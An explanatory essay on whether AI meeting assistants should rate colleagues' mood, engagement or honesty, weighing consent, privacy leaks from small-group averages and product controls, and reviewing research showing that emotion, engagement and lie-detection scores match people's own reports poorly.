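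The assistant also has to make its uncertainty clear. If it tells her, "He may have been annoyed, but he may have been short of time, and the transcript fits both," she can see how little there is to go on. She couldn't tell that from a score of 3 out of 10 for Martin. Even a clear warning won't help everyone equally. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) is based on interviews with 26 blind people who often use AI to describe their surroundings. Whether they liked seeing confidence ratings depended on how they used the app. A blind person asking about Martin also can't glance at his face to check a doubtful description.

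A direct test would ask people after a meeting how they had felt, then compare their answers with guesses from a colleague and from an assistant that had not seen the colleague's. Asking the assistant again with the colleague's suspicion included in the question would show how far its answer shifts toward that suspicion. None of these studies did this, so it is reasonable to hope that an assistant can give a useful second opinion when the question is carefully worded, but that hope is a poor defence of giving a score alone.

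## The case for answering under conditions

On the middle view, the assistant's response should depend on who asks, about whom, from what data and for what use. The junior colleague may want to know whether Martin's "fine, let's just do that" was friendly, while Martin's manager may want a mood score for Martin's file. On this view, the assistant should treat the two requests differently.

Workers' attitudes to similar technology also vary with the circumstances. Georgia Tech describes research by Das Swain's team on software that infers performance and wellbeing from sources such as webcams. Workers often accepted monitoring on a work device but were less willing to accept work apps on their personal devices. They also cared who would see the results and when.

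Providers, researchers and lawyers have proposed several conditions, and some products already apply them:

- Everyone present has opted in.
- The assistant gives results only for the group.
- Each person gets feedback about themselves alone.
- The assistant describes what people said and did, without inferring what they felt.
- The employer controls what the assistant will answer through a setting.
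- Nobody uses the answers in personnel decisions.

### Opt-in by everyone

If all eight people agree to scoring before the call, nobody is scored without knowing it. Opt-in also lets Martin accept the notes and turn down the scores, which the banner didn't let him do.

It is doubtful that he can choose freely if his employer is the one asking. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain how regulators read EU privacy law. The Board considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing, or really risking, harm. It accepts their consent only in exceptional cases, when neither answer has adverse consequences. Its example is a film crew working in an office, where staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere.

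Suppose Martin refuses to be scored on a call with his manager. If his refusal turns off scoring for the whole call, his manager loses the feature. If the assistant leaves out only Martin, the gap in the results shows that he refused.

Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, studied a similar problem by asking 15 people in six focus groups to imagine that their employer had introduced a wellbeing app, which managers encouraged but did not require. Some thought workers might agree to avoid disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. One had concerns about the app but would not raise them with a manager, for fear of being outed as autistic. But another thought a request to all staff would be fine as long as nobody singled out individuals. Most participants worked in technology and the app was imaginary, so the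 study is better evidence of why people might feel pressure than of how many would.

The participants suggested asking people to opt in rather than opt out, guaranteeing no penalty for refusing, and hiding each person's choice from their manager. An assistant could collect the answers privately and show scores only if everyone agreed. Otherwise, it would say that scoring was unavailable, without giving a reason. This would hide who refused on an eight-person call, but not on a call between Martin and his manager.

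Opt-in works worst for honesty scores, because refusing one makes a person seem to have something to hide. So Martin would find it hard to refuse even a colleague with no power over him.

### What participants can switch off

Makers of meeting tools mostly let people opt out of the recording or the AI as a whole. Read AI gives participants unusual power when its software joins a call as a visible attendee. Anyone can type "Opt Out" in the chat to make the software leave and delete everything it captured, without the host's approval. Typing "Read Stop" ends the recording but keeps a report on the meeting so far. Neither command works on Read AI's desktop and mobile apps, which record on the user's own device. People who suspect that someone is using one of these apps have to ask that person or the host.

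Stanford tells its users that only the host can start or stop Zoom's assistant, AI Companion, and that people joining a call where it is running must click "OK" or leave. *Zoom AI Companion*, a help page from the college CWI, lists two more options: asking the host to turn the assistant off, or staying without speaking or sharing video. Staying silent wouldn't work for Martin, who has to present his part of the project. In the forum thread *Participant Permission to have a meeting use AI Companion* (2023), a Zoom employee wrote that participants see a prompt for each AI feature in use. Scoring could have its own prompt too.

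*New user controls for Take notes for me* (Google, 2026) describes a more prominent notice before people join a Meet call and a way for eligible users to turn notes off. *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (Google, 2026) describes a stronger protection: participants must actively agree before notes, recording or transcription begins. However, administrators have to turn this protection on, and Google paused the rollout in June, saying it expected to resume within weeks. But in July, Google (2026) announced automatic notes for meetings of three or more people, on by default for two of its business plans from 21 September at the earliest. A company on either plan that left its settings unchanged would get the notes without the consent request.

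In Microsoft Teams, an indicator shows participants whether the AI is active, but starting transcription also starts the AI.

None of these controls lets Martin keep the notes but decline the scores. Everyone can also see who opts out by typing in the chat.

### Averages of small groups

Reporting only the group's result, without names, does not protect individuals well in most meetings because the groups are too small.

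Suppose that Martin, Anna and a junior colleague are the only people on a call, and the assistant reports an average mood of 5 out of 10. Their scores add up to 15. The junior colleague knows that she scored 8, so the other two scores add up to 7. If Anna mentions that she got 6, Martin must have got 1. Even if the average was rounded to the nearest whole number, Martin got either 1 or 2, provided the individual scores are whole numbers.

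In this example, private feedback makes the group average less private. Each person's own score is another piece of the sum.

A minimum group size only partly protects individual scores. Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* requires groups of at least five people for certain charts and group comparisons in Viva Insights, a tool that analyses how employees work. A meeting assistant with the same minimum could report an average of 5.5 for everyone on the eight-person call and 6 for everyone except Martin. The scores total 44 and 42, so Martin's score is 2, even though both groups are large enough. To prevent this, the assistant would have to refuse averages for overlapping groups, even when two colleagues each ask for one of them.

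Even a single average can reveal one person's view. If only Martin objected to the plan, "the group was slightly negative" is effectively a comment on Martin. One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study argued that anonymising and aggregating data did not protect privacy enough. Opting out may not help either. In Viva Insights, an opt-out doesn't apply to group-level insights or to queries about meetings.

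### Feedback about oneself, and description

Private feedback lets people learn about themselves without rating anyone who hasn't asked. The MeetingCoach dashboard worked partly this way. But a manager can still tell Martin to send his report, and he may not feel able to refuse.

"How did I come across?" is also partly a question about other people. If the assistant tells the junior colleague that she lost her audience, it is making a claim about seven people's attention. On a two-person call, the same comment would score the other person. The assistant can avoid this by commenting instead on how long she spoke, which terms she left unexplained and what questions people asked her.

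Limiting the assistant to description protects Martin in a different way, because he can check its statements about him against the recording. But a selection of true facts can still imply a judgement. "Martin spoke for 40 seconds, never mentioned the budget and left early" suggests that he was bored. If somebody ranks the team by speaking time, a list of those times becomes an engagement score. A strict rule against inference would also leave an autistic user without the help she wanted.

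### The employer's setting and the employer's promise

An employer can adapt a setting to local rules and agree on it with staff. But the people scored may need protection from the employer. Microsoft's earlier Copilot setting, for instance, protected nobody until an administrator turned it on. If Martin works for a client, his own employer may have no control over the assistant. It would be safer for the provider to set a minimum list of refusals that employers could add to but not remove from.

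A ban on using scores in personnel decisions addresses the consequences many workers fear most, but it is hard to enforce because the assistant can't see how people use its answer outside the chat. A manager who has read that Martin scored 3 out of 10 may write "lacks commitment" in Martin's review months later, perhaps without remembering where the impression came from.

Some harm doesn't depend on a personnel decision. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that one study participant, who had several health conditions, expected that knowing they were being analysed would harm their mental health. The ban is still worth having because it gives Martin grounds to complain if a score appears in his review.

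An assistant can check some of these conditions itself, such as whether it has a transcript or a video, how many people were on the call, whether the question is about the asker, and whether a draft answer claims to know somebody's feelings. It usually cannot check whether Martin agreed freely, whether the asker has power over him, or where the answer will end up. The middle view therefore works best when it relies on the conditions an assistant can check and treats the employer's promises as extra protection.

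### A useful partial answer

When the assistant should not give a score, it can often still help with the problem behind the question. If a user asks about the deadline, the assistant could quote Martin's two dates and any concerns he raised about the work. If the transcript contains no reason for the new date, the assistant should say so. It could then suggest asking him, "What would have to go right for you to finish by the end of the month?" That lets Martin explain himself, while "Why did you change your story?" would imply that the user had already judged him.

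When a remark is ambiguous, the assistant can go slightly beyond description and give two plausible readings, citing the surrounding words that support each. This interprets the remark without stating what Martin felt.

Telling users to ask the person can sound dismissive. Office 365 for IT Pros joked that users who could no longer ask Copilot whether their manager was happy could ask the manager, then conceded that this was embarrassing and that asking a computer was easier. The assistant can make the conversation less daunting by drafting the question, though someone junior would still face a risk in asking it. When a person said nothing, the assistant has little to offer and should report the silence without trying to explain it.

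### Nine requests under the three views

In the table, the assistant has only the transcript of the eight-person call, and only the asker has agreed to be scored. The "answer" column gives the careful version of that view, in which the assistant explains its uncertainty.

| Request | Refuse by default | Answer | Answer under conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise the objections people raised." | Summarises them | Summarises them | Summarises them |
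| "Who spoke least?" | Gives speaking times | Gives speaking times and possible reasons | Gives speaking times and warns that they don't measure attention |
| "How did I come across?" | Comments on the asker's own words only | Also estimates how others reacted | Comments on the asker's words and quotes the responses |
| "How did the group feel about the plan?" | Lists stated support and objections | Gives an overall mood | Gives a cautious overall reading if several people expressed views, with no number or breakdown |
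| "Who was disengaged?" | Declines; offers speaking times | Names people and gives reasons | Declines; offers speaking times and a question to put to the group |
| "Rate each person's mood from 1 to 10." | Declines | Rates everyone | Declines without opt-in by all; offers each person's stated concerns |
| "Was Martin lying about the deadline?" | Declines; quotes his statements | Gives an opinion with reasons | Declines; quotes his statements and suggests a question |
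| "I'm autistic. Was Martin's 'fine, let's just do that' sarcastic?" | Declines to interpret his tone; quotes the exchange | Gives the likeliest reading | Explains the plausible readings and drafts a question |
| "Describe Martin's attitude for his performance review." | Declines | Writes the description | Declines, even if Martin has opted in to mood scores |

The middle view is close to refusing by default when someone asks for a rating of a named person. The two positions differ most on the sarcasm question, where the middle view allows the assistant to interpret another person's words without that person's consent. The asker shouldn't have to mention autism to get this help.

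A manager could exploit the same permission by asking about Martin's remarks one at a time and assembling the answers into the profile that the assistant refused to write. Limiting the help to a few remarks would make this harder, but it would also leave an autistic employee who found a whole conversation confusing without enough help. The assistant would protect Martin better by offering only plausible readings of each remark, without concluding what he felt. Even twenty such answers wouldn't give the manager a score, though the manager could still use them to produce one.

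## Do engagement and sentiment scores measure what people feel?

Suppose the assistant gives Martin a mood score of 3 out of 10. Someone could check it by asking Martin how he felt (a self-report label) or by asking people who watched the call or read the transcript (an observer label). A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure, so the right check depends on what they want to know. Observer labels are suitable for checking how Martin came across, but the asker wanted to know how each person felt, and the best available evidence of that is what Martin says himself.

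Most research uses labels from observers because strangers can rate thousands of clips without contacting the people in them. A vendor could therefore report high accuracy at predicting these labels without comparing its scores with what anyone felt.

### Readers and writers

In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) compared the emotion labels people gave their own social media posts with the labels readers gave them. They collected 7,200 posts, each combining words and a picture, from 1,101 people, who labelled the emotions they had expressed. Three readers then labelled each of 1,440 posts, trying to reconstruct the author's answers. The researchers measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a reader names the wrong emotions or misses the right ones.

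Readers agreed with each other at 0.57 but with the writers at only 0.47. Taking a majority vote of three readers raised agreement with the writers only to 0.48. If the junior colleague and two teammates all think Martin sounded annoyed, their agreement may mostly show that they interpret his words the same way.

In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author expressed differed from the one they had felt during the event they described. The readers' F1 score was 0.25 lower on those posts. Authors tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they hadn't had. People in work meetings probably leave out at least as much.

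Software did about as well as the readers. A small model trained on authors' own labels reached 0.51, slightly better than an individual reader, and a general-purpose model with no such training reached 0.49. Knowing the background made a bigger difference, with readers scoring 0.61 on the posts where they best understood what had happened to the author and 0.34 where they understood it least. An assistant with only the transcript of one call may not know that a supplier let Martin down that morning.

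### Speech with both kinds of label

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether models trained on observers' ratings can predict how speakers rate themselves. The two scales were valence, which runs from negative to positive and is close to what products call sentiment, and activation, which runs from calm to excited.

They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

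CCC = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations (how widely each set spreads), and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. The CCC is twice the covariance of the two sets, divided by the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their averages. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

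The CCC is stricter than a correlation because it penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low. If three people rate their own moods 2, 4 and 6, and the assistant gives them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the CCC is 0.57 because every score is two points too high.

El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on MSP-Podcast, a collection of 151,654 snippets of podcast conversation that observers had rated, then tested the models on two other collections, MuSE and IEMOCAP. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues, averaging about two minutes, whose speakers rated their own feelings straight afterwards. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and the researchers used 2,411 segments that the actors themselves had rated after watching the recordings.

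The table gives results for models trained only on the podcasts. WavLM works from audio and Longformer from transcripts.

| Recordings | Scale and model | CCC with observers | CCC with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, unscripted | Activation, WavLM | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, unscripted | Valence, Longformer | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, acted | Activation, WavLM | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, acted | Valence, WavLM | 0.45 | 0.42 |

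On the unscripted speech, the audio model's predictions of excitement matched observers' ratings fairly well but hardly matched the speakers' own ratings. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues. But averaging the model's predictions over each monologue didn't improve the match with speakers' ratings, and the concordance correlation coefficient was −0.04.

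The researchers also gave the podcast-trained models further training on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings, then tested them on MuSE. Longformer's valence result rose slightly, to 0.34, but WavLM's fell to 0.04, probably because acted speech differs too much from unscripted speech. They also asked large language models with no special training to rate the transcripts, which is closest to what a meeting assistant does. On MuSE, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation.

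Human observers also matched the speakers' own ratings poorly, so these low figures don't only reflect failures of the software. El-Tawil and colleagues compared the observers' average ratings of each MuSE monologue with the speaker's own and found a CCC of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. The best models matched the speakers' ratings about as well as the observers did. Results look better on IEMOCAP partly because its speakers were acting and rated themselves from the recording, as an observer would.

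The models predicted valence much better when the content mattered to the speaker. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5, then compared its valence predictions across levels. On MuSE the CCC was 0.8 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but near zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP it was 0.7 and 0.65 at the top two levels and about 0.25 at the bottom. The exact pattern needs confirming, because the same model rated significance and predicted valence, and the researchers checked only a random 10% of its significance ratings for obvious errors.

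If this holds, it is a problem for mood scores in meetings. Much of a work call is dates, tasks and status updates, which would probably rate low on significance. The significant remarks may also be those where people say what they feel. If Martin says he has been losing sleep over the deadline, an assistant can tell that he is worried, but so can anyone who reads the sentence.

### Adding video and sound

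A model that processes the recording might do better than one that reads only the transcript, which leaves out Martin's sigh. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) tested models that accept video and sound as well as text. The main task was to rate arousal, another name for activation.

On clips of 24 actors saying one of two set sentences with various emotions, the best model's scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.715. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raised this to 0.83, at least as high as the human raters' reliability. On speeches in the Canadian House of Commons, where speakers may not face the camera and other people make noise, the best correlation was 0.456, or 0.5 after correction. Masking the background and cleaning up the sound did not consistently help.

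The small average error on the parliamentary clips was misleading because the models' scores and the human ratings both bunched near the middle of the range. Giving every speaker the average rating would have produced a typical error of only 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vendor could advertise a similar error for a score that barely distinguishes calm speakers from agitated ones.

Licht also found gender bias. In both tests, most models underestimated men's arousal more than women's, so women seemed more worked up by comparison. On the acted clips, the gap reached 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale for one model, while another showed no significant gap. In parliament, it was around 0.03 for most models, though one erred in the opposite direction. Human raters had also scored the female actors as more intense, and if those ratings reflected prejudice, the models' error added to it. Gaps this small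 would rarely matter for a single score, but they could affect comparisons between men and women across a company.

Models rated sentiment in parliamentary speeches better than arousal, and they rated sentiment better from transcripts than from video. Human raters who read the same speeches and those who watched them on video gave similar sentiment ratings, with a correlation of 0.711, but their arousal ratings correlated at only 0.119. An assistant that has only the text can therefore estimate how positive people sounded, but has little basis for rating how agitated they were. All of these comparisons use observers' ratings, so even the good results do not show what the politicians felt.

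*EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why video adds so little. The study used 4,000 Chinese and English clips with separate labels for the words, the voice and the picture. When the three agreed, each contributed about a third of the models' performance. When they conflicted, the video's share fell from 33.3% to 20.8%, and the models relied more on the words and the voice. In one example, a speaker says something affectionate with reddened eyes and trembling lips. If Martin grimaces while saying "fine, let's just do that", the asker needs help because Martin's words and face disagree, but the models make less use of the face in such cases.

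### What a face can show

The dispute about faces is older than these models. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on facial movements and emotion. Barrett explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not angry.

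Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, summarise a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants and six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. The average correlation between the expected expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. On average, people showed the expected expression in only 22% of the relevant cases.

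Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues analysed 604 photographs of professional actors performing written scenarios. The actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and half of their scowls came in scenes that were not about anger. When people judged a face together with its scenario, their ratings reflected the scenario more than the face.

Face-reading software had a similar weakness. Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) report in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* that it typically recognised 70 to 90% of stereotypical posed expressions. But when people reacted spontaneously to emotional pictures, software distinguished positive from negative reactions barely better than chance.

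The strongest evidence that facial expressions do track feelings comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, largely in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. Participants reported their feelings, most by choosing from 34 emotions. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of what people felt, including amusement, disgust and confusion. When reactions were averaged over many viewers, the feelings predicted from expressions correlated with the average reported feelings at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

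Those correlations are far higher than 0.31, but they describe groups. When the recording showed only one person, the correlation with the average feeling fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. One person's reaction captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average reaction to the same video in the United States, and 3.1% in Japan. That is enough to explain the drop, because multiplying each group correlation by the square root of that share gives about 0.27 for the United States (0.70 × √0.145) and 0.14 for Japan (0.80 × √0.031). Faces can reveal a good deal about how a crowd feels and still be a poor guide to how one person feels, because individual differences cancel out in an average.

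Cowen and colleagues' formula for averaging more people suggests that seven American faces would capture about 54% of the variation, which would raise the correlation to about 0.52. This is a reason to tell a presenter how the audience as a whole reacted rather than how Martin felt. The correlation would probably be lower in a real meeting, because the study's participants were all reacting to the same clip and were told to use their faces expressively. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-measuring software.

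A person's face predicted their report of their feelings better than someone else's face did. The researchers could not say how accurate these individual predictions were, because they did not know how reliable the reports were.

Their results also show that a score developed in one culture can be badly wrong in another. A model that learned from American expressions and reports had a correlation of 0.01 when they applied it to only 61 Japanese participants. The correlation rose to 0.67 after they adjusted for how strongly people in each country tended to move their faces. Expressions of joy and amusement were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. Without such an adjustment, a product could rate a colleague in Osaka as less happy than one in Ohio who felt the same.

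### Putting colleagues in order

A correlation of 0.3 is hard to picture, but it is possible to work out how often it would put two people in the right order. Assume that real moods and mood scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means roughly that each forms a bell curve and that they rise together in a straight line, with some scatter. For two people picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score really was in the better mood is

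1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. If r is 0, the chance is 50%, the same as a coin toss. If r is 0.3, arcsin(r) is about 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097. The chance is therefore about 60%.

The assistant would score seven people on the call, which makes 21 pairs. If a ranking by mood put 60% of pairs in the right order, it would get eight or nine wrong, compared with ten or eleven for coin tosses. Licht's best correlation in parliament, 0.456, corresponds to 65% of pairs in the right order, and a correlation of 0.8 to about 80%.

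The extreme scores that people notice are also misleading. Suppose Martin's score is two standard deviations below average. If the correlation between score and mood is 0.3, the best estimate of his real mood is only 0.6 standard deviations below average, and he has about a one in four chance of having been in a better mood than the average person.

The calculation is only a rough guide to a meeting. El-Tawil and colleagues report a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for valence, and the corresponding Pearson correlation can be somewhat higher. The studies also compared recordings of people who were not on the same call.

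Defenders of the scores could also say that self-reports are unreliable, so a mismatch between the two is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. This argument has some merit. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026), participants often chose one word for their emotion, such as "Tired" or "Hopeful", then described the emotion at length in ways that complicated or even redefined the word. A single number from Martin would also leave a lot out.

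Noise in self-reports lowers the measured correlation, but correcting for it would not make the ranking reliable. If 40% of the variation in people's self-ratings were noise, a measured correlation of 0.3 would imply a real one of about 0.39, and the chance of ordering two people correctly would rise from 60% to 63%.

### What counts as engaged

Engagement needs separate evidence, because someone can be cheerful and distracted, or miserable and listening closely. People also mean different things by the word.

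*Exploring Engagement in Hybrid Meetings* (Grassi, Calefato and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 people at three Swedish companies during real meetings that some attended in person and others remotely. After each meeting, participants rated how energetic they had felt, how meaningful the meeting was and whether time had passed quickly. During the meetings, they wore wristbands that recorded skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal. For some pairs, the researchers measured how closely the two people's signals moved together.

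The participants' reports and the wristband readings differed. Participants reported less engagement in afternoon meetings and in meetings of five or more people, but the wristbands showed no significant difference for either. The wristbands showed less arousal in meetings over an hour long, where reported engagement was not significantly lower. Two products could therefore give Martin different engagement scores for the same call because they were measuring different things. Skin conductance is also ambiguous, since someone furious about the plan may be just as aroused as someone fascinated by it.

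The study offers some support for using speaking time as a clue to engagement. Presenters and people who joined the discussion reported more engagement than those who only listened. But this is an average difference between roles, so it can't show which silent listeners were bored.

Researchers usually train and test engagement detectors on videos of people learning. Who decides what counts as "engaged" varies by dataset, as descriptions in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025), *DIPSER* (2025) and *OPEN* (2025) show.

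| Dataset | People recorded | Who judged engagement | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAiSEE | 112 participants | Ten annotators | Four levels for each ten-second clip |
| EngageNet | 127 users of a learning website | Three experts | Four levels |
| OPEN | Older patients in online rehabilitation classes | Annotators following an expert protocol | Engaged or not engaged |
| PAFE | 15 students at an online lecture | The students, with a check by experts | Focused, not focused or skip, every 40 seconds |
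| DREAMS | 32 people watching video clips | The participants | Self-rating every 40 seconds |
| DIPSER | Students in a classroom | Four experts and the student | Attention from 1 to 5 |

*PriorNet* (2026) tests one face-based model on four of these datasets: DAiSEE, EngageNet, DREAMS and PAFE. A good result on EngageNet means that the model's predictions matched labels from experts who watched the videos, whereas the labels in DREAMS came from the people filmed.

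OPEN is the closest to a work meeting, because its recordings come from group sessions on Microsoft Teams. Its annotators could judge how people felt and behaved, but they did not label cognitive engagement, because they had only video. This is a serious gap for the asker, who wanted to know whether her colleagues were following what she said, because people can look at the screen and nod while thinking about something else.

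Self-report labels have problems too. In PAFE, experts removed some of the students' answers when they did not match how drowsy the students looked, so observers still influenced the labels. DIPSER asked students to label the previous day's session and had them repeat the labeling if they recorded fewer than three changes in emotion or attention. A student who had paid attention throughout would still have had to report some changes.

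A single score for a whole meeting also hides how engagement changes during it. For *E3Sense* (2026), people watched videos of about 12 minutes and rated their engagement both overall and for each fifth of the video. The researchers trained their system to predict the ratings for the shorter segments, because the overall rating averages away the fluctuations they wanted to detect. *EduGage* (2026) asked 16 students about roughly one minute at a time. Martin's call lasted 50 minutes, and he might have been absorbed for ten of them and lost for another ten.

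### Cameras off, and people who look away

When somebody turns the camera off, a face-based model has nothing to analyse. The product can use the voice instead, which doesn't help with people who are only listening, or it can treat the missing video as evidence about engagement, as Read AI does. But people also switch cameras off because of a weak connection or a child in the room. Grassi and colleagues asked participants how often their cameras were on, but reported no effect of camera use on engagement, so their study can't settle whether a switched-off camera is evidence of anything.

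No published study seems to have tested engagement scores on autistic people, or people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in work meetings. There is reason to expect errors because of how researchers label the training data. Some people look away from a speaker to concentrate, or fidget while they listen. If observers label them as disengaged, a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. It could still score well in testing, because the test labels would contain the same mistake.

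Self-report labels would help only if the data included enough such people. PAFE has 15 students and EduGage has 16, so there may be one or two, or none.

### Whether stronger models will fix this

Newer models may well get better at agreeing with observers. In Guo, Liang and colleagues' *EmoS* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 was given seven emotions to choose from and, without special training, matched the human annotators' label about 61% of the time. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 reached 70.3% after the researchers trained it on their own data. The clips came largely from television and film, including the sitcom *Friends*. In the Chinese part of the data, all three annotators chose the same emotion for only 45% of clips.

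An even newer test, *E³mo-Bench* (2026), takes its reference labels from 15 trained annotators, who rate each video on their immediate impression. A perfect score on either test would not show whether a model can tell what people feel.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may exceed the figures here. But a model that perfectly reproduced the observers' valence ratings of the MuSE monologues would still reach a CCC of only 0.35 with the speakers' own ratings. To score higher, a model would have to pick up something the observers missed.

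Any improvement would most likely come from more context. When Bagdon and colleagues trained their model on people's descriptions of what had happened to them, instead of the posts those people had written, its F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60. For Martin, the equivalent would be his emails, his calendar and what he said in earlier meetings. His employer may already hold all of that, and an assistant with access to it might judge his mood better. But it would also be using far more information about his working life to produce a score he never agreed to.

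## Can an assistant tell who is being honest?

Researchers can compare a mood score with what the person says they felt. Honesty is harder to check, because someone who lied in a meeting has a reason to lie again when a researcher asks. In most studies, researchers therefore tell people when to lie or rely on outside evidence such as a court's verdict.

### Three questions about one deadline

The asker wants to know whether Martin was honest when he said his part of the project would be ready by the end of the month. She could be asking whether the statement was true, whether Martin believed it, or whether he meant to deceive anyone. These questions can have different answers, since Martin may sincerely give a date that turns out to be wrong, or give one he doubts and still finish on time. He may also repeat the official date when everyone on the call knows it is optimistic, which deceives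 nobody.

An assistant can investigate the first question without judging Martin. It can compare his date with the project plan, the supplier's delivery date and what he said in earlier meetings. This can show whether the date is realistic, though it can't prove before the month is over whether the promise is true. If a part Martin needs won't arrive until the following month, the person asking has a problem whatever he believed, and she can raise it without accusing him. The assistant should say which documents it used and how old they are, since Martin may have newer information.

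Documents can also provide evidence of what Martin believed. If he emailed the asker last week to say that the end of the month was impossible, the assistant can quote the email. That is much better evidence than a pause before he answered, though he may have changed his mind since then if somebody offered him help.

Language models tend to confuse whether a statement is true with whether the person making it believes it. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people argue for statements and report whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted its author's belief, even if the statement was true. In two of the three collections of arguments, people reported their beliefs before and after writing, because arguing for something can change a person's mind.

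The usual verbal signs of lying had almost no correlation with these labels. Models that did well on older collections performed near chance, which the researchers take as evidence that those models had learned quirks of the older data. Large language models, including the bigger ones, called most of the arguments truthful. Prompting models to reason step by step shifted the bias towards calling arguments deceptive. In their explanations, the models treated factual correctness as a sign of sincerity, so an assistant asked whether Martin meant what he said may instead be judging whether it sounds plausible.

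Arguing a case on request differs somewhat from lying to a colleague, and signs of deception may be stronger when more is at stake. But the study does separate what people believe from what is true, which a test of honesty has to do.

### How well people do

The standard estimate of how accurately people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually give. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

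People who saw only silent video were worse at judging honesty than people who read a transcript. Transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound gave similar results. An assistant that has only the words may therefore be missing little that would help a person judge honesty, though Martin's sigh could matter for judging his mood.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and the speaker knew each other. Martin's teammates know how often he meets his deadlines, so they may be right more than 54% of the time. That would be a reason to trust their experience of working with him rather than their ability to read his face.

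Later reviews give little support to face-reading. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that researchers have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and that the popular theory about fleeting facial expressions has no scientific support. *I Told You So!* cites an analysis in which nearly 75% of 158 possible cues had no relation to deception. It describes words as more promising, since liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more.

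*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* is more sceptical, putting the best theoretical detection rate from combining cues at 70%. It also describes simulations which assumed that journals slightly favour positive results. Under that assumption, the published evidence is just what we would expect if people could not spot lies from words or behaviour at all.

Relying on such cues can also be unfair to honest people. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that people speaking a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts even when telling the truth. If Martin is speaking a second language, his ordinary way of speaking could count against him.

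### How well models do

Language models have been biased both toward and against judging messages true. Markowitz and Hancock (2023), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that models judged between 67% and 99% of messages to be true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025), which collected 4,800 judgments from eight models, found that models built to reason before answering were less biased toward judging messages true than other models, but still more biased than people.

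A later set of experiments found the opposite bias in some settings. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes 12 experiments, led by David Markowitz, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. The 19,000 "AI participants" were personas the researchers gave to this one model, not independent judges. In one experiment the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Its accuracy was highest, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, where it judged 71.7% of statements to be true.

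On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic proportion of lies. The model called most honest people liars, so it did very badly when most people were honest. Because this bias changed with the setting, users couldn't correct for it by always trusting the model a little less or a little more.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the recordings. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested models on 121 clips from real trials and 320 staged videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, sometimes lying. About half the clips in each set were deceptive.

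| Model | Input | Accuracy on trials | Accuracy on staged videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown labelled examples | Transcript | 79.6% | 55.7% |
| Gemma 2, trained on the same collection | Transcript | 75.2% | 66.6% |
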